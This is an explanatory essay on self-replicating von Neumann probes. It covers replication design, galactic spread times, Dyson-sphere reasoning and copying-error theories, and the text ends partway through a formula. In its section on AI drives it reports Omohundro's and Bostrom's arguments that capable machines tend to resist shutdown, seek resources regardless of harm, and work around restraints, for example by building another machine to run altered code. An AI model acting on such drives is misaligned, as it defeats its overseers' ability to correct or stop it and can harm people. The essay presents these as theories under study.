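# Von Neumann probes that keep odd goals instead of building Dyson spheres

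## What a von Neumann probe is and how fast it could spread

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star and builds copies of itself there from local material. The copies fly on to other stars and do the same, so a civilization that launched a single probe could in principle end up with one at every star in the Galaxy. The probe is named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who showed in the late 1940s how a machine can build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, reports that Calder in 1978 and Boyce and Davies in 1979 speculated informally about such probes, before Robert Freitas made the first quantitative engineering analysis in 1979 and 1980.

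People who write about von Neumann probes usually expect them either to spread and turn planets into energy collectors, or to accumulate copying errors and break down. But the probes could also outlive the civilization that built them, copy themselves accurately, and keep pursuing a goal that looks pointless to an outsider, such as running an amusement for visitors who no longer exist. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how a probe passes its design to its copy, and how many times this has to happen before the probes have crossed the Galaxy.

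### How a machine can build itself

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann argued that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that the threshold lies in the millions of parts, if the parts come in one or two dozen simple types. He was trying to explain how living things reproduce and, over long stretches of evolution, produce things more elaborate than themselves, when a machine tool such as a lathe is more complicated than what it makes. A machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain a full plan of the product plus the rules for assembling it, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last.

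His design has three working units and a stored description. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls the units building, copying and control; von Neumann wrote them A, B and C. The stored description, or blueprint, is a long string of symbols. Picture the machine afloat in a tank of loose parts. It reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller C starts the copier B, which duplicates the blueprint symbol by symbol.
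2. C starts the builder A, which works through one copy of the blueprint, picks the parts it needs out of the tank and assembles a new A, B and C. This uses up that copy.
3. C attaches a fresh copy of the blueprint to the new machine and cuts it loose.

B must leave three copies of the blueprint for the machine to multiply. The builder consumes one, the offspring takes another, and the parent keeps the third. With only two copies, the parent would end up without a blueprint and would only have replaced itself.

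The builder follows the blueprint as instructions, while the copier reproduces its marks without interpreting them. The blueprint therefore needs to describe only the machinery, because the copier duplicates the blueprint itself. If it had to describe the whole machine, blueprint included, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) gives the dimensions of a version that lives on a grid of squares. It has a box of 80 by 400 cells and a tail of 150,000 cells that encodes only the box. The box builds a new box from this description, then copies its own tail and attaches the copy. The design stayed on paper for four decades. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and R. Nobili programmed in 1994 after extending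 von Neumann's rules a little.

A machine could also copy itself without a blueprint, by inspecting its own parts. Von Neumann considered this and thought it needlessly hard, since a blueprint written as a string is easy to copy in order, while the parts of a real machine connect in every direction. Freitas cites later designs by Richard Laing that manage it. A machine that copies by inspection would presumably pass on its own wear and damage, whereas one that works from a blueprint can produce an undamaged copy even when half ruined, as long as it still functions.

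The offspring does inherit any change in the blueprint. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university course notes, stresses that von Neumann's real aim was to find the logical requirements for inherited variation. Replication alone can be far simpler, as it is in crystals. He added a fourth unit, D, to stand for anything the machine makes beyond its reproductive apparatus, and asked what a random change to one element would do. A change in the body of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the blueprint leads the machine to build an altered design and pass on the altered blueprint. If the altered part describes A, B or C, the next generation is sterile and the line (one chain of descent, from the first machine through copy after copy) stops there. If it describes D, the offspring and all its descendants have a changed D but reproduce exactly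 as well as the parent did.

In a probe, D would contain the instruments, the mission and the final goal, which is whatever the machine pursues for its own sake. In von Neumann's scheme, damage to the copying machinery tends to stop a machine from reproducing, so it dies out, while damage to the goal can be passed on to copies. A real probe may not separate the two so cleanly, because the computer that runs its factory may also hold its goal. Still, the scheme shows how a machine could reproduce normally while doing something strange.

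### Closure and Freitas's probe

Von Neumann assumed that his machine had an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he ignored energy. A probe at an unfamiliar star would have to make its parts from rock, ice and gas. Engineers call the share of its own parts that a machine can make its closure. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a NASA summer study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon, where Earth could still ship any parts the factory couldn't make. Nobody can resupply an interstellar probe this way. Some near-term designs would make about 70 per cent of their own mass and bring microchips, solar cells and circuitry from home. But if the first probe carries a thousand sets of chips, it can never have more than a thousand descendants. Filling the Galaxy therefore requires closure of essentially 100 per cent.

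Freitas tried to show what this would take, starting from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star without stopping. His probe, REPRO, has to stop, so it needs far more fuel. It weighs 10.7 million tonnes at launch, most of which is helium-3 and deuterium. It cruises at about 12 per cent of the speed of light, then brakes and goes into orbit around a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet.

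There it lands a "seed" of 443 tonnes. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and over the next 500 the factory builds one new REPRO and fills its tanks from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas calculates that the seed's machines would need 390,000 years to build a starship directly. Building more of themselves first is faster because they grow exponentially, at 1.3 per cent a year, and the starship then takes only another 500 years.

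Scarce elements and electronics make closure difficult in Freitas's design. The factory must dig and process 3,860 kilograms of ore every second for 500 years, about two thirds of it just to get enough molybdenum. Chip-making robots work so slowly that the seed would have needed 709 tonnes of them, more than its whole mass. Freitas therefore had half of the machines allotted to this work spend 267 years multiplying as ordinary fabricators before switching to making electronics.

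He also protected the blueprint against errors and loss. Each seed carries six memory stores, all containing the complete plans for the probe, the seed and the factory. The factory reads two at a time and checks a third if they disagree. Three more are buried on the far side of the moon in case of catastrophe, and a new probe's stores are filled only after at least three of the originals have been compared. As in von Neumann's grid machine, each store holds instructions for copying itself rather than a description of itself.

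These numbers are scaled estimates, and some are bold. For the chemical make-up of the factory, Freitas used the material consumption of the United States from 1972 to 1976, leaving out a few items such as the carbon in car tyres. He assumed roughly a tenfold improvement in manufacturing technology and conceded that the ultimate feasibility of the ship was unknown. Ellery (2022), in *Self replicating probes in SETI*, is much more confident, arguing that self-replicating machines built from asteroid material are feasible and imminent. No one has yet built a machine that gathers raw rock and turns it into a copy of itself. Freitas found obstacles of mass, time and engineering, but no law of physics that would rule the ship out.

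Discussions of von Neumann probes often mention Bracewell probes, hypothetical messengers that Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960. In the standard scenario, a Bracewell probe enters the Solar System, picks up artificial radio signals, parks in orbit and repeats a human transmission back to its sender to attract attention. Language lessons can then begin. A probe counts as a Bracewell probe because it is a messenger, whether or not it copies itself. Freitas imagined REPRO building such messengers as a secondary task.

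A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a star that captures much of its light and gives off waste heat as infrared. Astronomers search for that heat, as Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) explains in an account of one such survey. A probe might build a Dyson sphere for reasons other than reproduction, but it does not need one to copy itself. Freitas estimates that a typical giant planet's atmosphere holds enough fuel for about ten trillion REPROs. A star system could host a working factory for a very long time and still look untouched from a distance.

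### How long it takes to cross the Galaxy

Suppose that probes advance in N hops of length d, fly at speed v, and spend a time r at each stop before the next generation leaves. The crossing time is then

T = N × (d/v + r).

Published estimates disagree mainly because their authors put different values on v and r.

*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) set r to zero. Its ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and, as Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* recounts, lose no time building new ones at each destination, so settlement crosses the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Ships would cover 65,000 light-years in that time, less than the Galaxy's width of about 100,000, so the figure fits a civilization that starts some way in from the edge. Hart's estimate rises to two million years if each colony pauses to establish itself. His travellers were living colonists,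 so the often-quoted 650,000 years was not an estimate for self-copying machines.

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, introduced the machines into the argument. He published his case in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980 and presented it to a wider readership in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981). *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a critical letter by Ornstein (1982), describes replacing humanoid crews with machines as a way to avoid the crews' cost and fragility. Tipler's best-known estimate, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, is that probes could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, for less than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several centuries.

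Tipler deliberately assumed nothing better than present-day rockets for propulsion. Spreading across 100,000 light-years in 300 million years means advancing at an average of one three-thousandth of the speed of light, and REPRO cruises about 360 times as fast. His assumption about the payload was much stronger. He took for granted a universal constructor with roughly human intelligence, a machine that can build anything it has a description of, and nearly all the difficulty lies in making one.

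In The Independent he also gave a faster version, in which the probes fly at 90 per cent of light speed, take about five years to travel between neighbouring stars and a century to make a copy, and explore the Milky Way in about three million years. Flight takes up only a twentieth of that time, so better engines would hardly help. Freitas's machine takes even longer to reproduce. For each hop of 10 light-years, it flies for about 83 years and builds for 1,000. At that rate it would cross the full width of the Galaxy in roughly 11 million years, in line with the ten million or so that Freitas gives for exploring it. A more recent range is 300,000 to 20 million years, which Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* attributes to the Hart and Tipler proposal.

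These spans are short compared with the age of the Galaxy, which Tipler puts at about ten billion years, more than thirty times as long as his slowest crossing. This leads to the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is at all common, somebody's ships or machines have had ample time to reach the Solar System, yet nobody has found any trace of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, although Gizmodo credits the argument to Hart and says Fermi never really made it.

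Hart and Tipler both concluded that the Galaxy contains no other technological civilization. That conclusion depends on more than a short crossing time. Somebody must have wanted to launch the probes, which Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed in reply to Tipler. The copies must also keep working and travelling, and they must be conspicuous once they arrive. In a later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler writes that extraterrestrial beings are "not obviously present" in the Solar System and concludes that they are absent from the Galaxy. This assumes that any probes here would be obvious. A factory that remade the planets would be hard to overlook, but one that sat on a small outer moon and left the planets alone might not be.

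Tipler's account also assumes that a probe's builders will still exist to update it. *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his 1980 remark that a von Neumann probe cannot become obsolete, since its builders can radio it the latest designs after it arrives. *Toward Distant Suns* suggests, from the record of Earth's primates, that a family of intelligent creatures lasts about three million years on average. That is a guess from a single planet, but if it is roughly right, then on Tipler's slow estimate the probes would spend about 99 per cent of the crossing with no builders left to send instructions. During that time, they would keep or lose the goal from their last update on their own.

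### How many times the blueprint gets copied

The Galaxy has something like 100 billion stars. If every probe turns into two, and each of those into two more, the population passes 100 billion after 37 doublings, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. This arithmetic alone doesn't show that probes could fill the Galaxy without any blueprint going through more than 37 copyings, a number that sounds easy to survive.

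The inference fails because the probes run out of room. A probe that hops 10 light-years at a time can be at most 370 light-years from home after 37 generations. If one probe settles in each cube of space 10 light-years on a side, a sphere of that radius has room for about 212,000 probes, a tiny fraction of 137 billion. Doubling outruns the available space much sooner. After 13 generations, doubling has produced 8,192 probes, and there are about 9,200 sites within reach. The next doubling would produce 16,384 probes, but only about 11,500 sites would be within reach. From about that point, most probes are surrounded by occupied sites, and growth continues only at the expansion front, the moving boundary between stars that probes have reached and stars they have not.

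The front moves one hop per generation. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, so the probe that reaches the far rim carries a blueprint that has been copied about 10,000 times in succession. Faster doubling doesn't reduce that number, because it depends on distance. A probe that made a hundred offspring at each stop would fill the neighbourhood sooner but would still need 10,000 hops to reach the other side.

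The figure depends on the route. Hops of 5 light-years double it, and starting at the Galaxy's centre halves it. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) models a factory that keeps building a new probe every 500 years. Its later probes could in principle fly past the occupied stars and land much farther out, which would shorten the chain but lengthen the flights.

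Machines that stay in one place also keep copying themselves. Freitas thought that good error correction might extend a factory's life to perhaps 5,000 years, after which it could be rebuilt from a new seed or from the plans in the buried stores. A factory rebuilt every 5,000 years for a billion years would be copied 200,000 times without leaving its moon, twenty times as many as the longest line of descent needs to cross the Galaxy.

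## Why replicators are expected to build Dyson spheres

A factory that spent a billion years on one small moon, rebuilding itself and leaving the planets alone, would not be doing what many writers expect of self-replicating machines. They expect the machines to grow until they have consumed the planets and surrounded the star with collectors. Different writers supply different parts of the reasoning, which comes to this:

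1. Probes can copy themselves from ordinary matter.
2. Almost any final goal is better served with more matter and energy.
3. A capable machine works this out and acts on it.
4. Nothing stops it.

If all four hold, every star that the probes reach ends up inside a Dyson sphere.

### Taking Mercury apart

Enclosing a star takes mining on the scale of a planet and a way to put the product into orbit, as well as probes that can copy themselves. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines could do this in the Solar System. They wanted to show that settling other galaxies would take few resources for any civilization able to settle its own. If so, aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to reach Earth, and their absence is harder to explain.

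The paper uses exploratory engineering, which looks for things that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. It makes two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever happens in nature. Since bacteria and brains exist, this implies that people will be able to build self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, so the size of a project is no obstacle, because machines can build the machines that do the work. The rest of the paper depends on both assumptions.

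Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson sphere is a swarm of separate mirrors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They think a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a network of struts is more likely, which would need less metal.

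Gravity is the main obstacle. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so the whole job equals a little over an hour of sunlight, provided that one can collect all of it. At the start the machines can collect almost none. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface;
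- a third of the sunlight that strikes a collector arrives at Mercury as usable energy;
- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material into space, for instance with electromagnetic catapults, and the rest goes into processing or is lost;
- turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury to lift more material for more collectors. In the paper's model, repeating this process dismantles the planet in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

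A rough calculation suggests that the early shortage of collected power sets the pace of construction. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, and the first square kilometre of collectors converts a third of it into 3 gigawatts of power. If 300 megawatts of that goes into lifting material off Mercury, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, the machines lift 33 kilograms a second. At that rate they would need more than 300 trillion years to take the planet apart. But in five years they lift 5.3 million tonnes, and half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If the collecting area grows 670-fold every five years, six rounds are enough to cover the whole sphere. At the same efficiencies and energy per kilogram, the finished swarm could lift an entire Mercury in about 65 hours.

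This is cruder than the paper's model, and a longer wait between lifting the metal and using it would add some years. But the details don't change the result much. If each round multiplied the area by only 67, the job would take about 46 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that exponential growth finishes the sphere within a few rounds, as long as the loop works at all.

A one-tonne seed would have to double about 68 times to match Mercury's mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Freitas's REPRO factory grows at 1.3 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 53 years. At that rate, 68 doublings would take about 3,600 years. The factory never comes near that size, because its program switches from growth to building a starship after 500 years.

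Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge some practical difficulties, such as cooling the planet's core during the work and keeping the collectors from colliding or shading one another. A bigger gap is that their five assumptions concern only the collectors. The catapults and factories would have to multiply just as quickly, and only the general assumption about automation covers that. Still, nothing in the plan requires new physics. A machine that could copy itself from raw rock would already have solved most of the problem, but without designs for the collectors, catapults and orbits, it would never build a Dyson sphere.

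### Using one star to reach the rest

Armstrong and Sandberg would use a Dyson sphere to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this figure on nature, where an acorn of about a gram grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from Freitas's design. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate a payload with magnetic coils, would launch the probes, so each probe needs a rocket only for braking.

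They assume that the launchers turn half of the energy they receive into kinetic energy. The launch times below are how long the sphere would have to devote all its collected power to the project.

| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
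| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies. The extra probes allow for collisions with dust, since a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as much large-grained dust between galaxies, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that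 includes the Milky Way.

The same method would change how replicators spread within a galaxy. An arriving replicator builds a Dyson sphere and then sends probes directly to all the other stars. This reaches nearly every star within two or three generations of the first arrival, whereas a lineage that hops from star to star needs about 10,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. A lineage that enclosed one star early on would go through far fewer generations of copying, so an odd goal would have fewer chances to change.

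However, Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilization wishing to stay hidden could enclose only one star in the Milky Way, or put small collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, and still reach every other star. Their engineering shows that probes could get everywhere with few resources, but it doesn't explain why they would enclose each star when they arrive. They would do that only if they had some use for the energy.

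### Why almost any goal seems to call for more

The usual argument that replicators would have a use for a Dyson sphere's energy comes from work on artificial intelligence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", including self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being turned off because it could then play no more games. It also tries to get more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because these would help it pursue chess, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it harms.

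Omohundro thinks this applies to almost any goal because he expects capable machines to become consistent in how they choose. Suppose that a person prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever, spending money and never ending up better off. A result in economics, the expected utility theorem, implies that an agent can avoid losing out in this way only if it acts as though it were choosing the action a with the highest value of

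EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome o, P(o | a) is how likely it thinks that outcome is if it does a, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A machine that can examine and rewrite itself, Omohundro argues, would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them where this was cheap enough.

The theorem doesn't restrict what U is about, so a machine could value chess, sand or an empty amusement park. Whatever it values, extra resources usually give it more options without removing any, so its best option is at least as good as before. This is a strong reason to expect resources to be useful for most goals. But the gain may be zero, and even a real gain may be smaller than what the machine gives up to get the resources.

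Bostrom (2012) argues for two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi indefinitely. If he is right, great intelligence would not lead a machine to drop an odd goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will try to gain resources, survive, improve their technology and keep their present goals, because doing so is useful for a wide range of final goals.

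Bostrom argues that a machine able to build von Neumann probes can gain the matter and energy of a large part of the observable universe by launching a single successful probe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each additional star were worth very little. In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet, could still use distant resources to build stronger defences around that region and computers that work out how best to run it. Heavy discounting of the future would not necessarily stop it from expanding, because the discount that reduces the value of a star gained in 100 million years also reduces the weight given to the resources used to launch a probe to it then.

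A machine that runs an amusement park for visitors who no longer exist might want only one park, on one planet. If it reasoned as Bostrom expects, it would still have grounds to turn the other planets into shields, spare parts and computers that look for threats to the rides. An odd goal doesn't by itself stop a machine from building Dyson spheres, so leftover robots with pointless goals might well enclose every star to serve those goals.

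Some goals would not lead a replicator to build Dyson spheres. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. It is less clear whether goals that a limited amount of matter can fully satisfy are also exceptions. Bostrom adds that a machine might have a final value that forbids some technology, or might avoid technologies that could threaten its own stability. Concern for its stability might also stop a machine from making distant copies that it could not trust. These exceptions would matter much more if builders deliberately chose such goals than if goals arose by accident.

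### When the valuable resource is information

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane also starts from the idea that intelligent agents converge on self-preservation and acquiring resources, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He sets aside whatever an extraterrestrial civilization ultimately wants and tries to predict its behaviour from these two instrumental goals alone, in an account he calls the dual-goals hypothesis.

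Lane argues that an advanced civilization would have little need for matter from other stars, because it could meet its needs more easily by recycling, substitution and mining near home. More efficient technology would limit its demand for energy, and a stable population would limit its demand for materials. It would still want information, which is easy to send home and which every living planet could add to. Other civilizations would be the main danger to its survival, so it would hide, station self-copying probes across the Galaxy, watch planets that might produce a rival, and destroy any rival that became too dangerous. Lane estimates that probes advancing at an average of 1 per cent of light speed, including the time they take to reproduce, could be in place throughout the galactic disc in about five million years, but he expects no widespread colonization. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*,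 Lane (2025) used the same two goals, information and survival, to argue that academics should consider whether an extraterrestrial civilization is active on Earth.

Lane's argument about transport works only if the resources have to be brought home. A machine that wants as many chess games as possible has no reason to ship matter anywhere, because it can play wherever it finds matter. Even Bostrom's guardian of a single planet could compute far away and send back only the results. Lane supports his claim about energy partly by pointing to the apparent absence of civilizations that use the energy of a whole galaxy. He then offers his hypothesis, which assumes that claim, as an explanation of why nobody has found extraterrestrials. He can't use the same lack of observations both to establish the assumption and to count the explanation as a success.

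He does show that "resources" need not mean sunlight and planets. A machine that tries to avoid detection has to weigh the energy from a Dyson sphere against the attention its waste heat might attract. Lane similarly argues that an empire of 100 planets is 100 times as observable as one planet, and that the discovery of one colony would probably reveal the rest. A surviving network of his probes would fill the Galaxy with self-replicating machines but leave almost every star untouched.

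### A machine that only follows its program

Omohundro and Bostrom are both writing about agents that plan. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal through the actions most likely to achieve it. Bostrom says that predictions from instrumental convergence become more useful as an agent becomes more intelligent, because the agent is then more likely to recognize what would help it. So the third step of the argument, that the machine works out the value of resources and acts on it, holds only for a machine that can represent its goal, consider plans far outside its normal routine, and choose among them by how well they serve the goal.

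A von Neumann probe might not reason about how best to achieve its goals. Tipler assumed roughly human intelligence, but Armstrong and Sandberg describe Freitas's probe as needing only basic AI. Its factory follows a fixed sequence of jobs and never needs to work out whether a thousand factories would serve its mission better than one, just as an acorn grows into a tree without any such reasoning.

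A probe would need some flexibility to survive in real star systems, because it would meet ores and faults that its builders had not foreseen. But it could be very good at finding new ways to extract molybdenum while its program fixed the quantity to extract. It would work out how to do each job without changing which jobs it did. Whether engineers could maintain that separation in a machine robust enough to survive is an open question, and the case for narrow probes depends heavily on the answer.

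A probe with only narrow competence may still expand without restraint. Bacteria multiply until they run short of food, without reasoning about resources. A narrow probe with the instruction "keep building copies while there is ore" could strip a planetary system as thoroughly as a superintelligence could. One with the instruction "build one starship, then run the park" would stop growing after the starship. How far such a machine expands depends almost entirely on its program, at least until copying errors alter it. The argument that most goals favour more resources does not apply to a machine that never uses its goal to make plans.

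A machine that can't plan is unlikely to build a Dyson sphere by accident. A program for copying probes might make too many probes, but it would not produce a coordinated swarm of mirrors unless its blueprint already contained the designs. A machine that can plan could invent those designs itself.

Builders might also prefer narrow machines for safety. Omohundro doubts that barriers can restrain a capable system, since it would treat them as problems to solve. If someone made it averse to changing its own code, for example, it might build another machine to run the altered code. A narrow machine does not search for such loopholes. Bostrom mentions a case from biology in which intelligence stops being worth keeping. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. A probe with a reliable routine and a stable moon might have just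 as little use for general intelligence, though it would be helpless if the routine stopped working.

### Whether anything would stop them

Even a capable planner with an open-ended goal needs room to expand. Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which is free to act as it likes. He allows that a late starter might find others had already taken every accessible star. An agent unsure whether powerful rivals exist also faces strategic questions that, he says, nobody yet understands well. An agent might also find expansion not worth the resources if it lacked efficient space travel or good ways to turn raw matter into something useful.

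A single civilization that builds self-replicating machines may be enough to spread them across many galaxies, even if all the others decide against it. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a preprint in which the astronomer David Kipping extends Hart's and Tipler's reasoning to the whole universe. In his model, waves of these machines begin to appear 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Half the universe would be full by now if a wave had started in only one galaxy in 240,000, or around about one star in 24 quadrillion.

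Kipping left mutation and differences in behaviour out of the model to keep it simple. In the model, each wave keeps spreading and transforms the places it reaches so that they become uninhabitable or no longer produce observers. His numbers therefore show how rare the builders could be if their machines never stopped and always transformed what they reached. They do not measure how often machines would behave that way.

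Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons for expanding into space. Enthusiasts for space settlement might launch probes on their own. Persecuted groups or criminals might flee. A civilization might spread to survive any local disaster or to keep rivals from taking the stars first. They also suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" everywhere to stop its own members from escaping, even if it did not want to use the universe for anything.

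Police probes would have to reach nearly every star, but they could do their work without enclosing it. Armstrong and Sandberg think the probes could remain unobtrusively in place, possibly forever, and that a single decision-maker could set their programming, which might then be unchangeable. If such probes had arrived first and were strong enough to suppress latecomers, they would obstruct any later line of machines that tried to enclose every star.

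## Copying errors: would a line of probes break down?

Probes that police the Galaxy forever and machines that enclose every star would both have to keep making working copies for many generations, perhaps 10,000 or so to cross the Galaxy star by star. If each copying did a little damage that was never repaired, a line of probes could fail long before it reached the far side.

Errors can enter through the stored blueprint or the machinery that carries it out. A bit in the blueprint can flip, so that the next factory follows a slightly different plan. The machinery can also get worse while the blueprint stays perfect. For example, a lathe with a loose bearing cuts slightly oval shafts, and the next lathe, which runs on those shafts, cuts worse ones. Computers are very good at finding flipped bits, but checking the blueprint doesn't correct faults in the machinery.

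"Error catastrophe" can mean a breakdown of either sort, because biologists have used the phrase for two different theories.

### Orgel's catastrophe and Eigen's

Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which are partly protein, so ribosomes help to make the next ribosomes. Orgel (1963), in *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis*, proposed that mistakes would eventually occur in the protein-making machinery itself, which would then make more mistakes, and so on until the cell died. This theory of ageing didn't require any change in the cell's DNA.

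Orgel (1970) published a correction under the same title, and mathematical models from 1974 and 1975 found that collapse was only one of two possible outcomes. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose that each generation of tools adds 1 micrometre of fresh error and also passes on b times the error it inherited:

e(n+1) = 1 + b × e(n).

Suppose each copy inherits b times its parent's error and adds 1 micrometre of new error. If b is 0.5, the error settles at 2 micrometres. If b is 1.05, it reaches about 160 micrometres after 45 generations and keeps growing. The line therefore survives if a faulty tool can make a product less faulty than itself.

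Living cells seem to show that machinery which makes itself need not get steadily worse. Orgel's theory predicts that old cells should contain more faulty proteins than young ones, but *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* reports that many experiments on various organisms did not support the prediction. Cells do have some help that a lone probe would lack, since a cell whose machinery goes badly wrong dies and its neighbours can replace it.

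Manfred Eigen's theory, from 1971, is about the blueprint. He asked how much information a genome can hold before copying errors overwhelm natural selection. Let u be the chance of an error in each symbol and L the number of symbols. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If the correct version leaves s times as many offspring as the altered ones, it keeps its place in the population only while s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives Eigen's condition:

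L < ln(s) / u.

With one error per million bits, and a correct version that leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, the limit is about 693,000 bits, or 87 kilobytes. If the correct version left a thousand times as many offspring as its rivals, the limit would rise only tenfold. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would also raise it tenfold.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) uses a population of two types to show that the correct version can be lost without the population dying out. Suppose an original probe leaves three offspring and an altered one leaves two, but the original is twice as likely to miscopy. When the original miscopies half of its offspring and the altered probe miscopies a quarter, each produces 1.5 good copies. At higher error rates the altered design takes over, even though the original still leaves more offspring in total. The population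 keeps growing until the altered probe also miscopies half of its offspring, so between these two error rates the Galaxy would fill with working probes, none of which carried the original blueprint.

According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the error threshold is "probably one of the most misunderstood concepts" in this field, and its position depends on how well the altered versions reproduce. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* explains that Eigen derived his formula for the case where one best version competes with equally inferior rivals. In a probe, many alterations would stop the factory. Those copies would leave no descendants to compete with the original design, and the line would survive as long as each probe made more than one perfect copy on average.

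Selection can't protect a goal that has no effect on reproduction. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine with an altered goal may copy itself as well as the original does. Then s, the ratio of their reproduction rates, is 1 and ln(s) is 0, so no blueprint is short enough to satisfy Eigen's condition. Such a goal would survive only if copying were accurate enough to preserve it without selection.

### Kowald's failing probes

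Axel Kowald, a researcher at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, applied Orgel's idea to spacecraft in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016). Kowald proposes that probes lose function from one generation to the next because their tools are imprecise, "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. If every civilization's probes failed this way, that would explain why nobody has found one in the Solar System.

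In his model, the working condition of a probe after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is a quality factor below 1. A probe in worse condition takes longer to copy itself:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d).

S_d is the condition at which copying stops, and k sets the overall pace. Kowald assumes that each copying loses 5 per cent of function, so q is 0.95, and that S_d is 10 per cent. He sets k at 425, which makes the first copying take 500 years, about as long as in Freitas's design. The stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at 1 per cent of light speed, so each flight takes another 500 years.

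The expansion slows from the start. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. By the fortieth generation, making a single copy takes about 15,000 years. Function falls to the critical level after about 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. Without any loss of function, they would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

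At Kowald's spacing, a sphere of that radius contains about 380,000 stars. If a thousand civilizations each filled such a sphere, their probes would together reach less than half a per cent of the Galaxy's stars, and observers elsewhere would see no probes.

The 5 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has a self-replicating factory on which to measure it. The range depends heavily on this number, because the line lasts for ln(S_d)/ln(q) generations:

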